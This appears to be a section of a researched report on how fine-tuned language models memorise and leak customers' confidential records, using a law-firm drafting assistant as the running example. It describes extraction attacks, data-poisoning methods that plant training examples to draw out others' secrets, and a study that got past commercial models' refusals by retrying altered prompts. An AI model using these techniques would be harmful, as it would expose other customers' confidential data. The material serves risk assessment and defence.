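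Supervised fine-tuning stored 92 per cent of the bits of two-digit secrets and 60 per cent of the bits of eight-digit ones, while GRPO stored none. Under GRPO, with eight samples per prompt, the model never wrote a correct eight-digit number, so it never received a reward for one. For a two-digit code that appeared 64 times in the training set, the model wrote 1,536 answers over the three passes, and at most ten were correct. The average code length of those secrets fell only from 9.1 to 8.9 bits, still worse than the 6.6 bits of a uniform guess.

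For the law firms, this suggests that a thumbs-up or thumbs-down is much safer to train on than a contract. Such a rating carries at most one bit, and the model cannot learn 3.65 from it unless it already writes 3.65 fairly often. But the experiment used a small model and a program that checked for exact matches, and a vendor's use of ratings could differ in several ways.

GRPO gives the least protection against storing information that the model already tends to produce. In the addition experiment, where the base model got 77 per cent of the sums right, GRPO stored about 57 bits of information specific to its training examples. Rewarding an answer reinforces its whole text, which can include a confidential figure if a lawyer put it in the prompt and the model copied it. GRPO compares drafts with one another, so the effect on the figure largely cancels out if every draft contains it. If only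 the well-rated drafts contain it, training makes the model more likely to produce it.

Vendors may collect corrected drafts as well as scores. When a lawyer corrects a draft and the vendor uses the corrected version as a training target, the vendor is again doing supervised fine-tuning on customer text. Corrections are especially risky because they tend to supply what the model could not have written by itself.

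The prompts used in reinforcement learning also leave traces. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) notes that these prompts can be confidential. Reinforcement learning has no fixed target whose probability an auditor could check, so *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) looks for changes in the model's behaviour. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) describes a test in which 64 known problems made up a tenth of the prompts in GRPO training. The traces were far weaker than after supervised fine-tuning, but accuracy on those problems rose to 17.0 per cent while accuracy on 64 held-back problems fell to 8.8 per cent. Because the sample was small, the gap could plausibly be from 1 to 16 percentage points.

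Training on ratings does not protect a record already stored in the weights. Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, used GRPO to train DeepSeek-V3.1, a large open model, on factual questions that contained no email addresses. The share of real Enron employees' addresses they could extract rose from 15.5 to 37.0 per cent. The model produced none of the invented addresses they used as a check. It had memorised the real addresses in its initial training. If the same holds for fine-tuned records, a vendor that trains on contracts and then on ratings might make the contracts easier to extract.

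### What raises or lowers memorization

*PrivAuditor* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of adapting language models and identified the main factors. Membership inference became more accurate with more trained parameters, more passes over the data and larger models, and less accurate with more training data. Measurements from 2025 and 2026 mostly agree and give better estimates of the effect sizes.

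Repetition has one of the largest effects on how much of a record the weights store. In the planted-secret experiment, supervised fine-tuning stored 4.5 of the 26.4 bits in an eight-digit number when the number appeared once in the training set, 18.9 bits when it appeared four times and 23.8 when it appeared sixteen times. *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs* (Bossy, Vignoud and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect with real medical records. The researchers mixed the records into medical training questions and copied 30 per cent of them ten times. After training, they gave the model the beginning of a record and checked whether it reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly. The results below are for adapters on Llama 3.2 3B, an open model with three billion parameters.

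| Adapter rank | Records continued exactly, one copy | Records continued exactly, ten copies | Accuracy on medical tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.03% | 0% | 50.9% |
| 16 | 0.05% | 0.3% | 51.2% |
| 64 | 0.3% | 21.1% | 51.1% |
| 128 | 0.4% | 37.4% | 51.0% |
| 256 | 0.6% | 49.0% | 54.2% |
| 1,024 | 0.6% | 49.8% | 53.0% |

At rank 64 and above, ten copies of a record made an exact continuation roughly 70 to 90 times as likely. Raising the rank from 16 to 128 increased memorization of the copied records more than a hundredfold without improving accuracy. The researchers lowered the learning rate (the size of each training step) as they raised the rank, so rank may not explain the whole difference. Memorization barely grew above rank 256. *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that memorization rises with rank and then levels off.

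Repetition is hard to avoid in business documents. A merger agreement may go through twenty slightly different drafts that all contain the same break fee, and software that removes identical files would keep all twenty.

Additional passes over the data, called epochs, act like additional copies of each record. Bossy and colleagues saw memorization rise with each epoch, and beyond a certain point it kept rising while accuracy hardly improved. A vendor that stops training at that point avoids some memorization and loses almost no accuracy.

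Larger models usually memorise more. With full fine-tuning, Ilić and colleagues recognised 82.6 per cent of training texts on GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, and 99.0 per cent on Llama 2, which has seven billion. With adapters, the rate rose from 1.5 to 17.6 per cent. Other factors also matter. In one of Bossy and colleagues' comparisons, a one-billion-parameter model memorised more than a three-billion-parameter one, and two seven-billion-parameter models behaved quite differently.

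More training data reduces memorization of the average record, because the records share a limited capacity. When Morris and colleagues gave a model more random data than it could hold, the total it stored stayed the same and each sequence got a smaller share. Ordinary text does not share the capacity equally. In a model trained on English text without duplicates, the passages with the rarest words were typically the most memorized. The passage with the rarest words of all, a run of Japanese, was the third most memorized, and the model could reproduce all of it from a single token. If rare figures and clauses behave like rare words, a vendor that adds customers to the pool gives the least protection to the records containing them, which are the ones that most need it.

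### Why studies of adapters disagree

Researchers agree that a model fine-tuned with an adapter generally memorises less than one fully fine-tuned on the same data. They disagree about whether the remaining memorisation is negligible, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in how thoroughly they tested for it.

Wang and Li (2025), in *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, fine-tuned GPT-2 models on scientific papers, had each model write 1,000 texts from only a start marker, and ran plagiarism software on the results. With full fine-tuning and twenty copies of each paper, the software flagged more than half the texts as paraphrases of training material, but it flagged almost none when the models were fine-tuned with adapters, regardless of the number of copies or the size of the model. Because the models received no other prompt, this test would not detect a record that surfaces only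 when someone supplies its opening words, as firm B's lawyer might by describing a similar deal.

Bossy and colleagues prompted adapters with up to 500 tokens of the real record and found that the adapters had memorised records, more so with larger models and more copies of the record. They suggest that Wang and Li's GPT-2 models were too small to show the effect. Rank probably matters too. Wang and Li used rank 16, and at that rank Bossy and colleagues' adapter continued only 0.3 per cent of the copied records exactly.

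Membership inference tests only whether a record was in the training data, so it can detect weaker traces than tests that require the model to reproduce the record. *LoRA-Leak* (Ran, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that earlier work found adapters invulnerable because it used a single attack. The study tried fifteen, several of which compare the adapted model with its base model. On medical questions, the best attack on an adapted Llama 2 scored 0.775, meaning that a training record looked more familiar than an unseen one 77.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The attacker had the weights of both models.

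The adapters' advantage over full fine-tuning depends on the model as well as the attack. In Ilić and colleagues' comparison, full fine-tuning exposed 55 times as many training texts as an adapter on GPT-2, but only 6 times as many on Llama 2. The gap narrowed partly because full fine-tuning's exposure rate was already near 100 per cent and had little room to rise. But the adapters' rate also grew about twelvefold, so a reassuring result on a small model is weak evidence about the larger model a vendor would sell.

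## How stored records come out in another customer's answers

A record stored in the weights reaches another customer only when a prompt makes it probable enough for the software to pick it. The probability that a model writes a given passage after a given prompt is the product of the probabilities of the passage's tokens:

P(passage | prompt) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_L

Here L is the number of tokens, and each p is the probability of the right token given the prompt and the tokens before it. A long passage therefore needs a high probability at almost every step. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) calculate that a 50-token passage comes out word for word once in 1,000 attempts only if its tokens have an average probability of about 87 per cent. For a break fee that takes up a single token to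 come out at the same rate, that token needs a probability of only 1 in 1,000 once the draft reaches that point.

The outcome also depends on the decoding rule, which the software uses to choose each token from the probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so a given prompt either always produces a stored passage or never does. Sampling draws tokens at random according to their probabilities. If "3.65" has a probability of 20 per cent and "3" has 25 per cent, greedy decoding never writes 3.65, while plain sampling writes it in a fifth of drafts. Top-k sampling first discards all but the k most probable tokens. k is often 40, in which case a stored figure that ranks forty-first cannot appear at that point.

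*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a Pythia model with 12 billion parameters. Greedy decoding, which always picks the top-ranked token, reproduced the first 36 tokens of a 50-token training passage. It then diverged because the model ranked the correct next token second, and the output never returned to the original. With top-k sampling, the model produced the whole passage 16.2 per cent of the time.

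Some stored text is impractical to extract. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code*. The paper counted a passage as memorised if the model gave it a higher probability than any comparable passage in a later book by the same author. Only 12.3 per cent of the book would very probably come out word for word within 100,000 attempts. The weakest memorised passages would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, which at 1,000 a second would last nearly seven times the age of the universe. However, these figures are for one prompt per passage, and a better prompt could make a passage far more probable.

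### Why one clean test says little

If a prompt brings out a secret with probability p, the chance of at least one disclosure in n independent queries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.001 and n = 1,000, this comes to about 63 per cent. With 3,000 queries it is 95 per cent. Real requests differ, so each has its own p, usually close to zero. Suppose the forty law firms each send 100 requests per working day, or a million a year between them, and 2,000 of these describe a deal enough like firm A's to have a 0.001 probability of producing the fee. The chance that somebody receives the fee that year is about 86 per cent, even if the other 998,000 requests carry no risk.

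Suppose the vendor checks for leaks by describing firm A's deal to the model once, with greedy decoding, and gets a draft with a fee of 3 per cent. Repeating the test would give the same clean result every time, because greedy decoding cannot produce a figure that ranks second. Sampling is a better check, but there would still be a nine in ten chance that all 100 sampled drafts would be clean.

Hayes and colleagues measured the gap between greedy decoding and repeated sampling on 10,000 Enron emails from Pythia's initial training data. On a model with 2.8 billion parameters, greedy decoding reproduced 1.3 per cent of the emails' 50-token continuations, while repeated sampling could reach 9.04 per cent. With 12 billion parameters, the figures were 3.07 and 16.07 per cent. Greedy tests can also rank models wrongly. Pythia 1B leaked more than GPT-Neo 1.3B under greedy decoding, but GPT-Neo leaked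 more under repeated sampling, so a vendor that chose its base model by a greedy test might pick the one that leaks more.

Greedy tests can overstate the risk for a single user. On the 2.8-billion-parameter model, it took more than 17 attempts per email before the share of emails with an even chance of coming out matched the greedy rate. One lawyer asking for one draft may therefore face less risk than a greedy test suggests, though the forty firms together face more.

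### What a rival customer would have to know

Researchers study three kinds of extraction, which differ in what the attacker starts with. With a known prefix, the attacker supplies text that came just before the secret in the training record and lets the model continue. Without a prefix, the attacker prompts the model to produce anything resembling training data and searches the results. To recover an association, the attacker starts from one fact, such as a person's name, and tries to get another fact that the records link to it, such as an address.

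A record's owner may not be the only one who knows its prefix, because firms in one trade often draft from the same templates. Firm B may already have most of the words around firm A's fee. Experiments on fine-tuned models show how much those words could help firm B extract the fee.

*On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) reports that fine-tuned models often reproduced phone numbers from their training data when given the text that came before them. The researchers used adapters to fine-tune two small models on Enron emails and decoded greedily. When an email appeared once in the training data, the models reproduced 33.5 and 44.8 per cent of the numbers exactly. With five copies, they reproduced 73.6 and 94.4 per cent. These rates may overstate the effect of fine-tuning, because Enron's emails are public and some of the numbers might already have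 been in the models' earlier training data. The study reports no comparison with the base models.

Szep and colleagues made that comparison on private hospital discharge summaries and found much less leakage. With 50 tokens of a real record as the prefix, greedy decoding recovered six patients' names from Llama 3.2 3B before fine-tuning and six after. On Llama 3.1 8B, the count fell from 13 to 8. One likely reason the results differ is that these names appeared only in the inputs, while the Enron models were trained to output the phone numbers. A contract-drafting model is trained to output clauses, so firm A's fee is closer to the Enron case.

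A model can leak the name of a patient other than the one the attacker asked about. Szep and colleagues counted a match whenever a model produced the name of any patient in the dataset. After fine-tuning, the number of distinct names matched rose from 558 to 1,236 for the 3B model but fell from 1,002 to 310 for the 8B model. The base models had never seen the records, so their matches were mostly common names that came up by chance.

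An attacker with a template also knows the words that come after the secret. Diffusion language models, which fill in missing tokens anywhere in a text instead of writing from left to right, can use those words directly. Wang and Asokan (2026), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, fine-tuned such models on Enron emails, then gave them the emails with the personal details blanked out. One model, LLaDA-8B, restored 40.5 per cent of the email addresses. Across the models, filling in blanks recovered 2.5 to 4.5 times as many personal details as continuing from a prefix. An ordinary left-to-right model of similar size recovered 35.9 per cent of the addresses from the preceding text alone. It did better than LLaDA when the attacker also used the following text to choose among the model's guesses, so using a conventional model does not protect against a rival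 who knows the template.

The closest parallel to a rival's position is a study of associations, *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026). Furukawa and Oprea built medical and legal conversations from questions posted on Reddit and added details of invented people, which the base model could not have seen. They fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on these conversations, then tried to recover a person's details from their name and varying amounts of other knowledge. The table gives the share of cases in which the right answer was among the attacker's top 50 candidates.

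| What the attacker knew besides the name | City, medical data: base → fine-tuned | Email address, legal data: base → fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.1% → 15.7% | 6.1% → 14.9% |
| A few keywords about the case | 12.2% → 19.8% | 6.6% → 12.4% |
| A summary of up to two sentences | 12.1% → 20.0% | 6.0% → 11.7% |
| The record with personal details removed | 8.0% → 22.6% | 5.7% → 13.6% |
| Only the subject area and usual format of the data | 7.6% → 22.3% | 10.6% → 20.3% |

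Knowing the usual format helped the attacker at least as much as having the redacted record. A rival law firm knows that format for firm A's contracts because it is in the same business. Larger models leaked more. When the attacker had a summary and five guesses, fine-tuning raised the recovery of email addresses by 4.8 percentage points on the 7-billion-parameter model and by 13.8 points on the 14-billion-parameter model.

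An attacker with fifty candidates still has to find out which is right. Dates of birth, which a model cannot guess from a name, came out in under 3 per cent of cases even with the redacted record. A break fee is easier to guess than a date of birth because a few values are common, but harder than an email address because nothing in the deal's name points to 3.65.

An attacker needs the least knowledge to extract records without a prefix. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) describes prompting open models with formatting markers that developers introduce in the later stages of training. Many of the resulting texts were identical or very close to real training examples. The researchers could recognise the real examples because they could compare the texts with the training set. A rival customer would not have that set, so they could not easily tell a real client's contract terms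 from plausible invented ones.

Firm B's most promising approach would therefore be to combine a shared template with something it already knows about the deal, such as the industry or the name of a party. It would not need firm A's text.

### Evidence from initial training data

Much of the best-known evidence concerns text from a model's initial training, before any customer fine-tuned it. According to *CTIGuardian* (2025), Carlini and colleagues showed in 2021 that short, probable openings could make GPT-2 repeat training text word for word, and Nasr and colleagues extended the idea to ChatGPT in 2023. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026) reports that the later attack made the model abandon its usual style of answering, which raised the leakage rate by orders of magnitude.

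In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening of a book and asked it to continue, then counted only long passages that closely matched the original. The table shows their results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Attempts needed to get past refusals |
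|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 258 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | None |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | None |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 5,179 |

Those figures come from the most successful settings for each model. Across eleven books still in copyright, most experiments recovered no more than 10 per cent. A famous novel is also copied and quoted widely across the internet, while firm A's agreement might appear once, or in twenty drafts. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how commercial safeguards perform than of how much of a contract would leak.

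Exact matching misses text that comes out with small changes. Estimating the chance of producing any such variant by sampling can take about 100,000 outputs per passage. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues developed a method that takes about as much computation as generating 20 samples. At each step, it extends each of the 20 most probable partial continuations with its 40 most probable next tokens, then keeps the 20 most probable results. It then adds up the probabilities of the finished texts that are within five token edits of the original. The true probability is at least this total, and may be higher because the search may have discarded other close variants.

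Greedy decoding with exact matching found 0.61 per cent of Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B, an open model, to be extractable. Allowing for sampling raised this to 1.42 per cent, and also allowing for small edits raised it to 2.57 per cent. On Llama 2 70B, allowing for both found 1,606 passages of *The Great Gatsby* that exact matching had missed. For 1,289 of them, top-k sampling could produce a close variant but not the exact text.

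### How long a match has to be

A model can produce a short piece of training text without having memorized it, just by predicting likely words. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) gives the field's usual minimum for claiming extraction as 50 tokens, or about 37 words. He criticises a study of books for counting matches of only five words, found in generated text roughly a hundred times as long as the books.

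To distinguish memorisation from prediction, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues compared Wikipedia passages that OLMo 2 32B had trained on with passages from later articles. Greedy decoding correctly continued 7.54 per cent of the training passages for ten tokens, but a test calibrated on the newer passages would wrongly flag 1.84 per cent of unseen text as extracted. About a quarter of the apparent extraction could therefore be prediction. Over 50 tokens, the figures were 0.74 and 0.04 per cent, and the second came from a single newer passage that matched older text.

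A break fee and a cutoff date are too short to meet the 50-token standard, but that standard guards against false claims and does not measure harm. Firm A loses its secret whether firm B receives those two figures or the whole agreement. Showing that the figures came from firm A's records would still require a comparison with a model trained without them. Cooper and colleagues recommend matched comparisons for text of any length. Some researchers doubt extraction as evidence because models can also complete text that was missing from their training data. Cooper and colleagues reply that the training data may have contained near-copies of some of that text, and that completing it does not undermine a claim calibrated against proper controls.

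### Disclosure in ordinary use

There is little direct evidence about accidental disclosure. The extraction experiments used prompts that researchers designed to bring out training data, and none measured how often confidential details appear in answers to ordinary customers' requests. Any estimate of how often a lawyer at firm B would come across firm A's terms by chance is therefore an inference.

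Most ordinary requests are unrelated to any particular stored record, so their risk should be far below the rates in these experiments. Hayes and colleagues' results also suggest that a person who asks only a few times will rarely see even an extractable passage in full. However, they counted only matches of 50 tokens, and a short figure can leak much more easily.

The design of a drafting assistant increases the risk of a leak, because a lawyer ordinarily submits a deal summary and asks for a clause, and that request has the same form as the inputs the vendor trained on. If firm B is working on a deal of similar size in the same industry, its lawyer may write a summary close to firm A's without trying to. Furukawa and Oprea's results on the usual format of the data make a leak through such a request plausible, but their attacker started from the name of an invented person in the training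 data and kept 50 candidates, while the lawyer supplies no such name and sees one draft.

A vendor could reduce this uncertainty by running its customers' past requests through the model many times and checking the answers for terms found only in one other customer's records. The results would apply to the vendor's own users and templates, which published experiments cannot reproduce.

### What limits on the service can prevent

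Rate limits reduce n. Hayes and colleagues note that a vendor can keep extraction unlikely by holding the number of queries below what an attacker would need. This works best against a single attacker who has to ask thousands of times, and less well if that attacker has several accounts. It does little to prevent accidental leaks, because their likelihood depends on the total number of queries from all customers. A cap of 100 requests per firm per day would still allow the million requests a year in the earlier example.

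Hiding token probabilities deprives an attacker of the best way to check a guess. In the Enron phone-number experiment, the model's probability ranked a correct number above an incorrect one about 91 per cent of the time. Membership inference can need even more detailed output. *Learning the Signature of Memorization in Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Cvejoski and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that compares the scores a fine-tuned model and its base model give to the whole vocabulary. It recognised 37.5 per cent of training texts while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of others. The detector cannot be used against a service that returns only text.

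Hiding only some of the probabilities is less effective. Google's interface for Gemini 2.5 Flash showed probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens at each step, so Furukawa and Oprea had to drop the part of their attack that corrected for common answers. Given only a person's name, they still recovered 13.2 per cent of email addresses within 50 candidates, compared with 5.5 per cent before fine-tuning. If the service shows no probabilities, a customer can estimate them by asking for many drafts and counting how often each figure appears. Hiding probabilities also does not change the chance of accidental disclosure.

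Refusals work only when a model can recognise that a request is improper. Ahmed and colleagues asked for copyrighted books openly, and two of the four models complied at once. The other two refused until the researchers had tried enough altered versions of the request, and one of them, GPT-4.1, refused again at the end of the first chapter. A drafting assistant has even less reason to refuse a request for a break-fee clause, because it is meant to write such clauses.

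An output filter can compare each answer with the vendor's stored contracts and block any long passage that belongs to another customer. The near-verbatim study by Cooper and colleagues did not test filters, but its results suggest that an exact-match filter would miss copies with small changes. One typical variant differed from the original only in the spacing around a dash, and its probability was 77.7 per cent. A filter that ignored spacing and allowed a few changed words would catch most of these variants.

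Paraphrase is harder to block. The model might write that the buyer receives "a termination payment of 3.65 per cent, stepping down to 1.9 per cent after a month and a half". That sentence may share no long run of words with firm A's clause, yet it discloses all three terms. A filter that searched only for the figures would miss "a month and a half". If it blocked each figure separately, it would also stop many legitimate drafts. Searching for the three terms together would work better, but the vendor would first have to identify which combinations are confidential in every contract it holds.

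A visible block can also leak information. If the assistant drafts clauses with a fee of 3.5 or 3.7 per cent but withholds one with 3.65, firm B learns that 3.65 probably appears in another firm's files. The vendor can reduce this risk by silently generating another draft, though a customer who notices that one figure never appears could still infer the same thing.

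## How contributed data and further fine-tuning increase leakage

Besides querying a pooled model, a customer can contribute training files that change what the model stores and repeats. If the vendor also lets customers fine-tune the pooled model for their own use, a customer can then alter its own copy. Either step can make other customers' records easier to extract, and further fine-tuning might do so even if no one intends it.

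### Planting examples around a secret

Data poisoning means planting training examples to change a model's behaviour. It was usually done to make a model fail, but Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022) showed in *Truth Serum* that it could also make a model leak other people's data. They trained small versions of GPT-2 on Wikipedia text that contained a six-digit secret after a 125-token passage. The attacker tried all million possible numbers after the passage and ranked them by how much more probable each was in the target model than in models trained without the secret. Without poisoning, the median secret took 9,018 guesses to find. When the attacker planted 64 examples and chose an unusual passage to precede the secret, the median fell to 230.

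The planted examples repeated the passage with a string of zeros after it. Training on them made the model give the zeros a high probability and every other number a very low one, so the one real record containing the true number had a much more visible effect. Planting the secret itself would not have helped, even if the attacker had guessed it, because the model would then have given that number a high probability whether or not anyone else's record contained it.

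Firm B could try this by submitting contracts that use a common template with an absurd break fee. It would need to know more than about six words of the text directly before firm A's fee, which a shared template could supply. But firm B probably could not choose the wording of firm A's contract, and when the attacker lacked that control, the 64 planted examples reduced the number of guesses needed by a factor of only about 3.5. The attack also relied on token probabilities, which many services hide.

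Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Landscape Poisoning*, developed an attack that makes the model write out the secret. The attacker knows the form of the target record, such as a staff file with a social security number, and plants copies of the form with wrong numbers. Each copy starts with a short string of tokens, which the attacker must compute on a model with the same architecture as the vendor's. Such a model is easy to get if the vendor started from a well-known open model. The string causes ordinary training on the copy to make its wrong number less probable in the normal form. Training on the real record makes the true number more probable, so it ends up far more probable than neighbouring numbers. Using planted data alone, the attack extracted up to 86 per cent of secrets from language models.

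Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect a model, and Tramèr and colleagues point out that this holds even when other people have poisoned the dataset. Al Mamun and colleagues found that a standard form of differentially private training stopped their model from writing the secret, but an attacker who could look up the loss on candidate numbers still recovered it. A differential privacy guarantee covers everything anyone can compute from a model, including losses, so the recovery suggests that the limits in those tests were too loose to protect the secret.

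### Teaching a model to produce other people's questions

Both of those attackers already knew the text around the secret. The attacker in Furukawa and Oprea's study knew only the data's general subject and the text the model generated, and did not know which base model the vendor had used.

The training set held 5,040 honest records, each a mathematics or coding question with a worked answer. The attacker contributed some ordinary records and planted a second example for each one. The input of this second example was a request for a question on a topic such as quadratic equations, and the target was the attacker's own question. The model learned from these examples to answer such requests with questions like those in its training data, and it did the same with questions that other people had contributed. After training, the attacker requested questions on up to about 400 topics, used their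 own small model to drop topics that produced only predictable questions, and used the remaining queries on the other topics.

The table gives the share of other people's questions that a model reproduced almost word for word, with up to roughly a fifth to a quarter of the characters differing.

| Model and data | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned, nothing planted | Fine-tuned with 50 planted examples |
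|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, mathematics | 0.04% | 2.38% | 8.84% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 0.51% | 1.84% | 4.55% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B, mathematics | 0.46% | 1.85% | 3.15% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 0.36% | 2.31% | 2.79% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B, mathematics and code | 0.26% | 1.21% | 5.97% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics and code | 0.00% | 1.90% | 5.85% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, mathematics and code | 0.26% | 1.84% | 2.28% |
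| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics and code | 0.34% | 1.19% | 0.84% |

Planting fifty examples, about 1 per cent of the training set, increased extraction in seven of the eight cases, though by widely varying amounts. More queries also increased extraction. With 100 planted examples and an average of 1,000 answers per topic, the attacker recovered 19.31 per cent of the mathematics questions from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

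Adding honest data did not weaken the attack. When Furukawa and Oprea enlarged the training set from 2,500 to 10,000 records and kept the number of planted examples at 100, the extraction rate on that Qwen model rose from 6.79 to 7.51 per cent. Without planted examples, the rate at the larger size was 0.90 per cent. A vendor therefore cannot assume that pooling data from more customers is safer, at least at the sizes they tested.

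### How far this applies to business records

A mathematics question contains no confidential figures, and the matching rule could accept a question with a wrong number. A contract extracted with the same accuracy might have the right wording but the wrong break fee. The attacker also had no list of the real questions to check the results against.

The attack was less reliable on a dataset that mixed finance questions with general instructions. With 100 planted examples, the near-verbatim extraction rate rose from 3.06 to 6.65 per cent on Mistral but fell on both Qwen models. The dataset's instructions averaged only 12 tokens, and the base models already produced similar ones, so matches were harder to attribute to memorization.

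The most important difference is that the main experiments trained the models to predict the questions as well as the answers. Many vendors compute the loss only on answers. When Furukawa and Oprea did that, most of the near-verbatim leakage disappeared:

| Model and data | Planted examples, loss on questions and answers | Planted examples, loss on answers only | Nothing planted, loss on answers only |
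|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 6.48% | 1.70% | 1.19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 2.77% | 1.07% | 0.93% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics and code | 1.28% | 0.38% | 0.61% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics and code | 6.07% | 0.77% | 0.61% |

Planted examples still raised the share of questions that leaked in paraphrased form, for instance from 1.88 to 2.89 per cent on Llama with mathematics and code. A vendor should probably train on answers only in any case, since this has little downside and reduces the leakage of inputs.

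For the contract-drafting assistant, this would mainly protect the deal summaries, which are inputs. Firm A's clause is a target, so the vendor has to train on it. Firm B would not need to plant examples to teach the model to write clauses on request, because every customer's data already does that. Planted examples would help firm B more with extracting summaries. It could pair a request such as "describe a hospital merger" with a summary of one of its own deals.

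### Why filtering planted examples is hard

Furukawa and Oprea tested whether three programs that look for unusual text, and a language model acting as a judge, could catch the planted examples. The best filter caught 39 per cent of them, but 63 per cent of the examples it flagged were legitimate. Although the judge was told to remove anything that did not help with solving problems, it caught only 4 per cent. The planted examples were ordinary questions on the right subject and barely changed the quality of the model's answers, so the vendor's usual quality tests would probably miss them too.

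Limiting what a contributor controls may be more effective. In one version of the experiment, the attacker could only chat with a hosted model whose conversations the vendor later used for training, so the hosted model wrote all the answers. Extraction from the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics reached 3.49 per cent with 100 planted examples, compared with 8.44 per cent when the attacker also wrote the answers. Similarly, a vendor that takes only finished contracts from its customers, and writes the summaries and requests itself, would stop firm B from pairing requests with texts of its choice. Firm B could still plant contracts with false figures, as in the attack by Tramèr and colleagues. To detect this, the vendor could look for one customer submitting many near-identical documents that differ in a single term.

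### Recall that returns after further fine-tuning

A model can stop producing a record while its weights still hold information about it. In Zhang and Mireshghallah's experiment with Enron addresses, training on unrelated facts made such information accessible again, more than doubling extraction. In *Sleeping Secrets*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether an attacker could deliberately recover such information without having any of the original records.

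Researchers trained six open models, the largest with four billion parameters, on 3,000 pairs of names and email addresses derived from the Enron emails. After further training on Wikipedia text, the models recalled fewer of the addresses. To simulate an attack, the researchers asked each model for the addresses that went with certain names, kept the 50 answers to which the model gave the highest probability, and trained an adapter on them without using knowledge of which were right. Recall of 100 target addresses rose by 6 to 21 percentage points, depending on the model.

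Training on wrong answers can help an attacker because different name-and-address pairs depend on many of the same weights, so an update that makes one pair more probable can do the same for others. Recall on GPT-2 Medium rose from 42 to about 57 per cent even when the attacker used invented names and none of the target addresses appeared in the adapter's training data.

The gain depended on the model's earlier exposure to the 100 targets. When the researchers applied the same adapters to a matching model that had never seen the targets, it got 13 per cent right both before and after, presumably by guessing from the names. The adapters had therefore not simply taught the model how company addresses are usually formed. Other tests found conditions under which the method fails.

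| Test | Recall before the attack | Recall after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium, trained on the targets | 42% | 63% |
| Matching model, never trained on the targets | 13% | 13% |
| Names paired with random addresses | 1% | 1% |
| Addresses outside Enron's own domain | 46.0% | 46.7% |
| After moderate unlearning | 71.0% | 71.3% |
| After stronger unlearning | 32% | 32% |

The test on addresses outside Enron used an earlier version of the attack with three rounds of training. Unlearning here means extra training to make particular answers less probable. Li and colleagues tried one such method on one model.

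The random addresses most resemble a break fee, because neither can be guessed from a name. On this evidence, an attacker who has only the model's own answers would probably not recover the fee. An arbitrary figure may be hard to recover once a model has truly stopped producing it.

But firm B, unlike this attacker, has genuine records from the same training pool, namely its own contracts. Li and colleagues tested the equivalent by training an adapter on 50 real pairs from the original data. For addresses outside Enron, recall rose from 46 to 80.7 per cent. Some of that rise may reflect better guessing, since this comparison did not include a model never exposed to these addresses, and they did not report the same test on random addresses. The result still suggests that a fellow customer is better placed than an outsider to recover old records.

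The attack as designed needs token probabilities to choose the 50 answers. Hiding the probabilities would weaken the attack but not stop it, because an adapter trained on 50 randomly chosen answers still raised recall on GPT-2 Medium from 42 to 53 per cent.

### Books recalled after fine-tuning, and a dispute about the evidence

In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) reported a similar effect in GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1. They fine-tuned these models to expand plot summaries into full passages, then gave them summaries of books not in the fine-tuning data. Models trained only on Haruki Murakami's novels reproduced text by more than 30 other authors, with some matching runs longer than 460 words. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o produced no matching run longer than 26 words.

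The sequence is clearest in Llama 3.1 405B, because its developer published the model both before and after the training that turned it into an assistant. Liu and colleagues measured the share of a book's words that fell within any match of at least five words. This share was as high as 92 per cent for the original model and between 10.5 and 24.5 per cent for the assistant. Fine-tuning the assistant on Murakami's writing raised it to between 49.7 and 80.3 per cent.

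Cooper considers the measure invalid as evidence of memorisation because it counts matches this short. He adds that the prompts could supply some of the matching words. The summary in each prompt was about half as long as the passage and kept its events in order, so a good model could rebuild short phrases from it without having memorised anything. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on synthetic stories instead of real books, it still scored 19.4 per cent on *The Handmaid's Tale*, although its longest run was only 18 words. Cooper says the researchers should have applied the whole procedure to books published after the models were trained, which the models could not have memorised.

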